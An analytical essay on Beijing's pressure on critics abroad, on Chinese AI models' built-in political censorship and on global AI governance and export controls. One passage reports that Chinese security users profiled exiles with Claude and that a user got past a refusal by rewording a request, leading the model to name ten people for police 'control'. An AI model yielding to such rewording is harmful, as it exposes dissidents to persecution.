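The national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 is written to apply to anyone, anywhere. In principle, an American who has never visited the city commits a crime by campaigning in Ohio for sanctions on its officials. Hong Kong police have offered bounties for exiled activists, initially HK$1 million (about US$127,000) each. Nineteen people were on the list by the spring of 2025, and the police added 15 more that July, most of them with smaller bounties.

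On Christmas Eve 2024, Hong Kong police named Carmen Lau, a former district councillor living near London, at a press conference. A few months later, five of her neighbours received an anonymous letter from Hong Kong encouraging them to take her to the Chinese embassy and collect a reward. Hong Kong's government says it does not send anonymous letters. Police in the city questioned her aunts and uncle after she joined a protest in London. British police advised her to avoid protests and buy a personal alarm. The advice was sensible, but avoiding protests would partly silence her, as Hong Kong's police wanted.

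No democracy is likely to extradite Lau, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia suspended their extradition treaties with Hong Kong in 2020. The warrants instead cut exiles off from home. Frances Hui, who also has a bounty on her head, said in CIVICUS Lens' *The message is chilling* (2026) that the government cancelled her passport and that anyone who sends her money may be committing a crime. The authorities have jailed relatives of some exiles. They have also prosecuted Joshua Wong, already in prison for his part in the unofficial primary, over his earlier work with the exile Nathan Law. Wong pleaded guilty in September 2026 to conspiring to collude with foreign forces and is awaiting sentencing.

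### Australia and the price of an inquiry

Beijing also puts pressure on governments that criticise it, usually through trade. In April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the origins of covid. A week later China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef.

In May China suspended imports from four large Australian abattoirs and put duties of about 80% on barley. During the rest of the year it restricted coal, cotton, timber, lobsters and copper, and its duties on wine eventually reached 218%. China said it was responding to unfair pricing, pests and faulty paperwork. But in November its embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 complaints. The list included the call for an inquiry, Australia's ban on Huawei equipment and its laws against foreign interference, as well as "unfriendly"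 news reports and government money for a think-tank that criticised China. To resolve some of these complaints, the Australian government would have had to tell journalists and researchers what to write.

The economic damage was smaller than many people had feared. In September 2021 Australia's treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said that exports of the affected goods to China had fallen by about A$5.4 billion over a year, while exports of the same goods to other countries had risen by A$4.4 billion. He had good reason to make the loss sound small, and the losses varied widely between industries. Barley and coal soon found other buyers, but winemakers lost a market worth more than A$1 billion a year and had no substitute for it. China never restricted iron ore, Australia's most valuable export, because Chinese steel mills needed it.

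Beijing's pressure changed Australia's tone but not its policy. Australia did not withdraw its call, and China joined the other members of the World Health Organization in agreeing to a review of the pandemic response. Australia also kept the laws and the Huawei ban, and in 2021 it agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. The government elected in 2022 spoke more softly and suspended its complaints at the World Trade Organization while Beijing reviewed the duties. China removed the barley duties in August 2023, the wine duties in March 2024 and the last restrictions on lobsters that December. Other governments may still have concluded that criticizing China is expensive, and trade figures would not show any calls for an inquiry that they held back as a result.

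Companies and universities give in to Chinese pressure more easily than governments because they have no voters to answer to and often depend on Chinese customers. In January 2018 Chinese authorities made the hotel chain Marriott shut its Chinese website for a week because a customer survey had listed Tibet and Taiwan as countries. Marriott apologised and dismissed an employee in Nebraska who had used its account to like a tweet from a Tibetan group.

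Sheffield Hallam University, in England, had a department that studied forced labour in Xinjiang. China blocked the university's website, which hurt student recruitment, and security officers questioned one of its staff in Beijing. In early 2025 the university told Laura Murphy, the professor who led the research, to stop. After she threatened to sue, it apologised and let her resume. The university also blamed losing its insurance cover after a libel case, so Chinese pressure may not have been the only cause.

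### AI in Chinese police work

Chinese police and their contractors now use AI in these campaigns. Much of the evidence comes from American AI companies, which can see what people ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics.

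Operators announced the death of a living dissident, Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. They posed as American immigration officials to warn another dissident that his or her public statements were illegal. They said they had tried to silence a critic named Hui Bo on the social network X by insulting him until he replied, filing thousands of complaints about his replies and creating dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that impostor accounts filled the search results for his name.

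The same campaigns mostly failed to reach the public. In one report the user said the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, had attracted more than 300 shares or comments. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights abuses in Inner Mongolia. The model refused, and the operators apparently went ahead with other tools. OpenAI found YouTube videos from the campaign with fewer than ten views each. The campaign's most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

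AI seems to be more useful for finding and studying critics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese security users who had its Claude models profile exiles and write daily briefings about them. One local state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau also wrote a manual so colleagues could repeat the work. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found religious affairs intelligence work, once done by "many teams of analysts", being done by a single office with an AI assistant, which produced thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target.

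Surveillance that requires less labor could still change who is in danger. A police force that needs a team of analysts for each exile will concentrate on the famous ones. If software can do most of the analysts' work, the police can also watch less prominent people, such as a student who briefly attended a march.

Chinese operators do not depend on American models. OpenAI's user reported that teams had run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, where no foreign company can see what they do. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but Klein said some users had moved to open models when its safeguards got in their way. Claude's safeguards also failed at times. After a refusal, one user reworded the request and got Claude to name ten people inside China for police "control". The two companies probably saw only a small part of the activity, and Anthropic says it chose the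 most notable cases, so their reports cannot show how common it is.

In August 2025 two scholars at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that used AI to profile people and design propaganda for them. According to the documents, GoLaxy had tried to influence public opinion in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had collected information on more than 100 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the account, and the scholars did not show that it had run a campaign in the United States.

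Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy known as Teacher Li, shows how much effort a single critic can attract. He posts protest footage from China on X. OpenAI found Chinese users attacking him in two separate operations, and Anthropic found a Chinese cyber police unit monitoring his account. Police in China have questioned people who follow him. He was still posting when OpenAI checked in late November 2025.

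### Elections and power stations

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators joining in Americans' arguments about their own affairs. Beijing would have little reason to do this if it only wanted silence about China. One group, probably employees of a private company working for provincial governments, posed as ordinary Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. Another attacked American tariffs and asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not Xi.

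Neither campaign reached many people. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign at the bottom of a six-step scale of how far such operations spread. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in linking opposition to them with a foreign power, though it acknowledged that Americans' concerns about them were real. The two campaigns show that some Chinese operators want to slow down a rival as well as protect the Party's reputation, but neither campaign promoted one-party rule.

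Election interference is a harder test, because it can affect who governs. Canada has investigated it more thoroughly than most countries. A public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue reported in 2024 and 2025 that China had interfered in the 2019 and 2021 elections. It found that foreign interference had not decided which party formed the government, though it might have affected the result in a few constituencies. Canadian intelligence believed that Beijing helped whichever candidates seemed friendly to it, regardless of party. Kenny Chiu, a Conservative, did not seem friendly. He had proposed a public register of foreign governments' agents, and he lost his seat in 2021 after false claims about the proposal spread through Chinese-language media. The inquiry could not establish whether those claims had caused his defeat.

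In Canada's 2025 election, transnational repression of a candidate was also election interference. Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate in Toronto, was on Hong Kong's bounty list. A rival politician told Chinese-language reporters that anyone who took Tay to the Chinese consulate could claim the reward. The rival apologised and later withdrew from the race. Officials who monitored the election found an online campaign against Tay that included a mock wanted poster, and police advised him to stop canvassing in person. Tay lost, but the online campaign attracted little engagement and probably did not decide the result.

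American intelligence agencies saw a similar pattern in 2024, judging that China was staying out of the presidential contest but working against congressional candidates from both parties whom it considered hostile, especially over Taiwan. The accusations about the 2025 Philippine election also fit this pattern. In each case Beijing seems to have cared about what the candidates would say or do about China, and none of these investigations found it backing a party that wanted to end elections.

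Taiwan is different because Beijing wants to govern it. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state posted a recording, probably made with AI, in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had left the race, endorsed another candidate. YouTube quickly removed it, and Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist, won. The parties Beijing prefers in Taiwan also support free elections, but unification on Beijing's current terms could end those elections.

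Outside Taiwan, China's interference looks like another way of demanding deference, but that word understates the harm to people in democracies. Voters in Tay's Toronto district could still vote freely, but Tay could not safely canvass door to door.

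## Spreading Chinese AI models and AI rules

Chinese AI models can extend the Party's limits on speech to people outside China. DeepSeek's chatbot generally declines to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, wherever the user lives. Chinese companies have given away some of the world's most capable open-weight models, and developers in many countries have built products on them. Beijing is also asking other governments to support its ideas about how the world should govern AI.

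### How political limits get into a model

China's rules for public AI services took effect in August 2023. They require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or harms national unity. The rules cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company could legally offer Brazilians an uncensored model. But building a second version would cost money and could anger officials at home, and companies generally release the same model everywhere.

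A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to comply. Companies must sample each source of training text and reject it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes calls to overthrow the socialist system. They must then check that the finished model refuses at least 95% of a list of questions on forbidden subjects, and no more than 5% of a second list, which includes questions about China's political system and history. Because a model that avoided politics altogether would fail the second test, companies have to teach it acceptable answers, usually through extra training after its initial training.

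The company adds the last limits to its hosted product, the website or app that runs on its own computers. The standard requires a filter list of at least 10,000 keywords. In January 2025, people using DeepSeek's app saw it write several sentences on a forbidden subject and then delete them, apparently because a separate filter had caught them.

Chinese officials describe much of this as AI safety. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, cite a safety test from a think-tank under China's industry ministry. Its "content safety" section covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. They argue that Beijing has so far judged models' safety mainly by whether they threaten the Party, though Chinese rules also deal with copyright and child protection.

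### What survives a download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model leaves the company's filters behind but takes the effects of its training.

| Limit | Present in the downloaded model? | Can the new owner remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the training text | Yes | Partly, by training the model on the missing material |
| Learned refusals and approved answers | Yes | Largely, by further training |
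| Keyword filters on the website or app | No | There is nothing to remove |

The learned limits can also spread to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, cites earlier research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. DeepSeek built some of those smaller models from Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, so a model with an American base can still have Chinese limits.

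A determined owner can undo most of a Chinese model's censorship by retraining it. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained to discuss the subjects China censors. It used some 40,000 prompts in several languages, covering about 300 of these subjects. The retrained model answered freely, but researchers later found that a compressed copy of a smaller version still gave some answers in line with the Party's views. Retraining may therefore suppress the censorship without erasing it.

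Perplexity had the engineers, computing power and commercial reason to do the work. Someone using DeepSeek's free app can't do it, and a small company that downloads a model to answer customers' questions about parcels has no reason to.

### What the tests found

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers that echoed the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI ran copies of DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the filters on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference.

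TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Party lines in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. CAISI chose the questions for their political sensitivity, and the great majority of answers still did not repeat such lines. Chinese speakers overseas, whom Beijing already tries hardest to influence, would see such lines more than twice as often as people who ask in English.

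CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American companies to win this market. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also criticized DeepSeek's performance, cost and security. But the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found a similar gap when they put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from both countries. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Ernie Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, refused 32%. OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%.

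Counting refusals misses subtler changes to a model's answers. Models such as R1 write out their reasoning before answering, so researchers can compare the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers for 646 sensitive prompts. The model rarely refused outright, but it often mentioned sensitive material in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer or reworded it, sometimes adding language closer to the government's. Part of this is ordinary summarising, since any answer leaves out some of the reasoning behind it. But the differences were greatest for prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or urged people to act together, the kind of speech that censors on Chinese social media remove most readily.

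Earlier researchers had tested models distilled from R1 on similar subjects and found a much higher rate of refusals. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for another. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) applied the same kind of test to models that interpret pictures, using some images that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. It describes a shift from refusing to answer towards answering from the government's point of view. That shift could make censorship harder for foreigners to detect, since they can at least see from a refusal that something is missing.

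American and European models have political limits too. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about a wide range of political figures, in all six official UN languages. They found some censorship in models from all three, usually as either refusals or selective omissions but rarely both. In 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections. But Google chose its limits and can drop them, while a Chinese company needs its regulators' approval.

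The Party also influences American models without any Chinese company's help. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that American models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. They traced part of the difference to articles from Chinese state media in the training data. Beijing has put a vast amount of free text on the Chinese-language internet, and developers train on it.

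Noels and colleagues also found that developers mostly tailor censorship to their home audience. A Kenyan who asks a Chinese model about corruption in Nairobi should therefore run into few of the limits that apply to questions about corruption in Beijing. The models protect the Chinese Communist Party rather than authoritarian rulers in general, in effect deferring to the Party on their users' behalf. A foreign ruler could still adapt an open-weight Chinese model to avoid discussing the local opposition, but could do the same with Llama.

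### Who uses Chinese models abroad

Nobody can count how often people run a model on their own computers, so estimates of use rely on downloads and web traffic. DeepSeek's downloads rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation that September, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The percentage is so large partly because few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek at the start of 2025.

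A study published in November 2025 by researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, found that Chinese developers had supplied 17.1% of the previous year's downloads of open models and American developers 15.8%. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because an automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a single copy can serve a million customers.

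Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the chatbot market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing products, so it had little reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's high share in Belarus, Cuba and Russia is probably due more to American companies restricting their services there than to dictatorships preferring Chinese AI. In Africa, it probably matters more that DeepSeek is free.

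Democracies and rich countries also use Chinese models, mostly as a base for their own products. Airbnb said in 2025 that its customer-service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built earlier versions of its model for South-East Asian languages on American models, but released a version based on Qwen in November 2025. These customers wanted a cheap model that handled their languages or tasks well. Their choice is as weak evidence of their politics as a democracy's purchase of Huawei cameras.

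### Opinion and dependence

There is little direct evidence on whether using a Chinese model changes what foreigners think of China. The closest research concerns slanted AI systems more broadly. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a later survey had also shifted towards it.

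The experiment measured opinions soon after people had finished writing, on a subject many had no firm view about. Few foreigners have firm views about Tibet either, so a slanted answer might influence them. But most chatbot requests are about things like code, homework and emails. Someone in Lagos would encounter DeepSeek's slant only when asking about China, and newspapers and other chatbots would offer different accounts. The risk is greater if a school system adopts one Chinese model for every pupil, because pupils may not know which subjects it avoids.

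Dependence is a more practical concern. An open-weight model keeps working without its maker's support, unlike Geedge's firewall, which needs constant updates from China. If Alibaba cut Singapore off, AI Singapore would still have its copy of Qwen, but it would lose access to improved versions, and its copy could be out of date within a year. It could then switch to an American or European model, but it would have to repeat much of its own training.

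Customers who use Chinese models through a Chinese company's servers are more exposed, because the company can change the answers or end the service at any time, and Beijing can order it to do either. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, adds that foreign use of Chinese models could create markets for Chinese chips, cloud services and other equipment. A country that bought all of these would find it much harder to switch to other suppliers than one that had only downloaded a model.

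### Beijing's proposals for governing AI

China has proposed international rules and institutions for AI since 2023. Most of its proposals concern poorer countries' access to AI and *sovereignty*, meaning each government's right to regulate AI at home.

| Date | Proposal | Sovereignty and access | Where political controls could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Obey local laws when selling AI abroad; every country has an equal right to develop it | Its ban on using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems" |
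| July 2024 | UN resolution on building AI capacity | Help developing countries acquire skills and technology | Nowhere obvious |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Respect sovereignty, share infrastructure and support open-source development | Common standards and safety tests |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation and training, mainly for developing countries | Any standards its members adopt |

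Like Xi's wider initiatives, the ban on interference would protect every ruler who dislikes outside scrutiny. A government could invoke it against a chatbot that accurately described its rigged election. The ban looks harmless because few governments want foreigners to use AI to manipulate their citizens. It would also apply to some of China's own conduct, such as the fake accounts that OpenAI found arguing about American tariffs.

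China's position has been popular at the UN. The United States and more than 140 other countries co-sponsored the 2024 resolution. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. China has taken advantage of the contrast. On 5 May 2026 its vice-minister of science and technology told a UN meeting about China's role in shaping UN frameworks for AI. Wong and Fedasiuk think Beijing gains diplomatically from this even if its involvement has been mostly for show.

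China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, on the day Beijing published its action plan. Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Kazakhstan and Pakistan had bought Geedge's censorship system, but Indonesia is a large democracy. The agreement commits members to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", words that any government could accept. The organisation is based in Shanghai, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing.

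Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in the same city the next day. He called the new organisation "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to *From technology challenger to rule maker* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. According to Tan, Xi offered in the speech to train thousands of people in the developing world, promote Chinese open-source models and help other countries develop AI. Beijing also released a plan to promote those models overseas and set up international AI cooperation centres.

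The Chinese training resembles what the United States already does. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes young people in Burkina Faso learning digital skills in an American-sponsored programme based on American technology. In Suzhou, China, trainees from Indonesia and Laos study industrial automation along with the Chinese perspective on AI. Both programmes should produce customers for the sponsor's technology, and neither requires the trainees' governments to change how they rule.

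Technical standards are a more likely way for political controls to spread. A developing country without its own AI regulator might adopt a Chinese safety test because it is free and ready to use. If the test kept its questions on territorial sovereignty, an American company would have to train its model to answer that Taiwan belongs to China before it could sell there. Wong and Fedasiuk warn more generally that the spread of Chinese standards would create costs and "political dilemmas" for American companies, though they do not identify a country that has imposed such a test. A government that copied one might well replace Beijing's forbidden subjects with its own, using a Chinese method of censorship to protect itself, much as buyers of the Great Firewall have done.

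### Sharing the models or keeping them back

How China treats its best models is a rough test of its aims. We would expect a state to share them as widely as possible if it mainly wants influence, and to keep them at home if it mainly wants to protect an advantage. China tried to do both in 2026.

On 7 July Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a later Financial Times report that officials were considering limits on foreigners' downloads of model weights but would still let them use Chinese models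 as a service.

A proposal followed on 16 October, when two ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. It would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict other large models if they met any of three conditions, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported from an account linked to the state broadcaster:

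- training that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations
- more than two trillion parameters, the internal values that a model learns
- capability among the top ten models in the world

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above the second threshold, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). But the draft contains large exceptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, and companies could still sell access through websites, apps and other online services. Open-source releases would get simplified licences, which the account linked to the broadcaster described as automatic. The account also said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained permission to release open models and license their technology overseas.

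The commerce ministry gave security reasons for the controls, including the danger of AI systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the ministry denied singling out any country. Washington had acted on similar fears in June, when it asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from the company's two strongest models, but it later lifted the restriction. States with very different political systems can use the same controls, so withholding a model reveals little about whether a government wants to spread its ideology.

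The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. It would let most Chinese AI keep flowing abroad but give officials a legal way to stop it. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply. Beijing could use that threat to secure deference, because foreign start-ups and research institutes have come to rely on cheap Chinese models.

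The test is therefore not clear-cut. Giving away weights spreads Chinese technology, but Beijing cannot take back a downloaded model from a government that offends it or stop someone from retraining the model to discuss Tiananmen. Keeping the weights and selling access would protect China's advantage and give Beijing more control over users. The draft also points towards selective sharing, since exports tied to cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra support. Beijing could eventually reserve its best models for friendly governments, though the reported terms don't tie access to a country's political system.

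China's models also currently trail America's, and giving them away is a good way for a follower to win users. The third condition in the draft would matter much more if China took the lead. If Chinese companies built all ten of the world's most capable models, the export restrictions would cover all of them, and officials in Beijing could decide which countries received them.

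## How a decisive AI lead could change Chinese ambitions

Even if Chinese companies built the world's ten best AI models, other countries could still refuse much of what Beijing asked. They would have slightly weaker models of their own, as well as armies, markets that China needs and, in a few cases, nuclear weapons. The United States now has roughly that kind of lead, of several months, and China regularly defies it. A decisive lead would have to be much longer, or turn into military and economic power much faster.

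### How far ahead is far enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a short lead in AI could be militarily decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagined superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, doing the work of a billion scientists and completing decades of weapons research in a few years. He expected a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War, when it defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. If AI was rapidly improving itself, he thought a lead of months might be enough. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines and tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

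For an AI lead to become decisive, AI would have to speed up work in the physical world as well as in software, and factories would have to build what it designed. The leader would also have to do this before rivals copied or stole the technology or attacked the computers running it. Aschenbrenner expected a tremendous temptation to attack early.

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think-tank, doubts that either China or the United States will get so far ahead. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), published by AI Frontiers, he points out that Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely and at much lower cost. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years. A monopoly can also achieve little while it lasts. The American one did not stop Communists from taking over Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the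 Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI models are becoming interchangeable. Among users of Cursor, a programming tool, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. This turnover is good evidence about what programmers will pay for, but a laboratory with a decisive system might never sell it.

Past patterns may also stop holding as AI does more of the research. Anthropic argues that a company with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods and use its models to build their successors, which turns a lead in computing into a lasting lead in AI. This reasoning makes a decisive lead more likely in general but a Chinese one less likely. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. To overcome that, China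 would need a breakthrough in chipmaking, a method that needs far fewer chips, or stolen American models. Aschenbrenner thought China could steal the methods and then build data centres faster than the United States. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 involve smaller leads. In the one it hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China gets similar abilities only in 2029 or 2030. In the one it fears, Washington leaves gaps in its controls. Anthropic's announcement says Chinese firms could then overtake America, but in the detailed scenario they are still a few months behind. China gains ground by adopting AI faster at home, by hacking, and by selling cheap models that run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres across poorer countries. Anthropic thinks this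 would give Beijing significant influence over those markets, but does not describe China becoming impossible to resist or replacing other governments. By Aschenbrenner's reckoning, only the United States is near a decisive lead in either scenario.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in more than limits on its Chinese competitors' chips, because it also recommends penalties for copying American models and government help in selling American AI abroad. Anthropic gave a separate warning about AI in September 2026. In a Chatham House comment, *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) advised readers to take that warning seriously, but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

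### Police who cannot refuse an order

A decisive lead could make it easier to control people abroad. Rulers need others to enforce their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Tiananmen Square and went to prison as a result. In 1956 many Hungarian soldiers joined the uprising or stood aside, so Moscow had to rely on its own troops.

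Anthropic thinks powerful AI could free rulers from this dependence. Aschenbrenner describes millions of robot police, AI systems that check every citizen for signs of dissent, and an army that obeys one leader perfectly and so can never stage a coup. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts whether our political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he considers China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and says "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He also accepts that Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from it.

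AI surveillance would help a foreign ruler even more than a domestic one, because a foreign ruler needs enforcers who speak the local language and has less reason to trust them. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio, a foreign power would need more than 600,000 officers to watch the Philippines, not counting informers. AI that understood Tagalog and Cebuano could do most of the listening and reading.

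A decisive AI lead could also make up for the lack of a disciplined local party, which is one of the main obstacles to exporting China's system now. Beijing might rule another country through software, machines and a small staff. That country would look more like a colony than a copy of China, but its people would still have lost their own government.

China could control another country through AI alone only if machines could enforce orders as well as monitor people. Software can work out who is organising a strike in Cebu, but a person or robot still has to arrest them. Until robots can do that in large numbers, Beijing would need local police willing to follow the software's advice and a local ruler willing to command them, which would be closer to supporting a regime than to conquering a country.

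The best objection is that AI would reduce the work needed for every kind of control, including the mildest. A small newspaper in Peru now escapes Chinese pressure because hardly anyone in Beijing has time to read it. An AI system could read every newspaper, court ruling and ministerial speech in the world, draft a complaint about each one that offended the Party and suggest which local company to threaten. Easier enforcement would therefore make worldwide deference practical well before worldwide conquest, and it would not give Beijing a reason to want conquest.

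### Countries that could no longer say no

A decisive lead would also remove the threats of war, sanctions and lost customers that restrain Beijing now. If those threats explain why China has mostly left other political systems alone, it could stop doing so once they are gone.

Aschenbrenner writes that the Party might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, "leaving each to their own", but that the history of such dictatorships makes this a terrible bet. Much of his evidence concerns people and places that Beijing already governs or claims, including the Uyghurs, Hong Kong and Taiwan. This evidence shows that the Party will use great force to keep control, but it is a weaker guide to what the Party would want from distant countries such as Brazil.

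American history gives some support to his fear. After the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal, Washington became more willing to decide who governed other countries. It forced Haiti's generals to give way to an elected president in 1994 and overthrew Saddam Hussein in Iraq in 2003. The comparison is imperfect because many American leaders believed that everyone should live in a democracy, while Chinese leaders describe their system as suited to China. But Washington also had strategic reasons for invading Iraq, and Beijing could have strategic reasons to intervene abroad even if it didn't want to spread its ideology.

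The main objection to this route is that China would not need to replace a government that could not refuse its demands. If Beijing could quickly ruin Thailand's economy, Thailand's elected ministers would probably obey, and China would not have to run the country's hospitals. A more powerful China could then interfere less in who governs other countries, because any government would do what it wanted.

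Elections would make it harder for a dominant China to keep other governments compliant, because each new leader might defy it. The Philippines moved towards China under one president and away under the next. To avoid starting again after each election, China might want to vet the candidates, as it does in Hong Kong. It could do this purely for convenience and let the remaining parties keep their own ideologies. If it excluded only parties that refused its orders, voters would still have a choice about taxes and schools. But if it also banned every serious rival to the government, it would have exported something close to one-party rule.

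### The choice in invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how AI could push Beijing towards or away from exporting its political system. Suppose Beijing gains 6 from another country's deference and loses 2 in obtaining it, while exporting its system there would gain it 8 and lose it 10. The extra gain might come from greater reliability or from prestige at home. The losses include those from deploying soldiers, local resistance and the reaction of other countries.

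| Invented case | Deference | System export | Better for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 − 2 = 4 | 8 − 10 = −2 | Deference |
| AI cuts both costs by 80% | 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 | 8 − 2 = 6 | System export |
| AI also raises the value of deference to 7.5 | 7.5 − 0.4 = 7.1 | 8 − 2 = 6 | Deference |
| AI cuts both costs by 80%, but a safer Party values both half as much | 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Deference |

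In the second row, Beijing's preferences have not changed. It always valued exporting its political system more than staying focused on its region, but before AI, the extra cost held it back. Beijing switches to export when costs fall by more than 75%. The Party's past restraint is therefore not conclusive evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead, even if its leaders have been completely sincere.

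In the third row, AI makes deference almost as good for Beijing as export, perhaps by letting it check whether a government is keeping its promises and punish it within hours if it isn't. The cost of exporting its system would then have to fall by about 94% before export became the better choice. The result depends on whether AI does more to lower that cost or to make converting other countries unnecessary.

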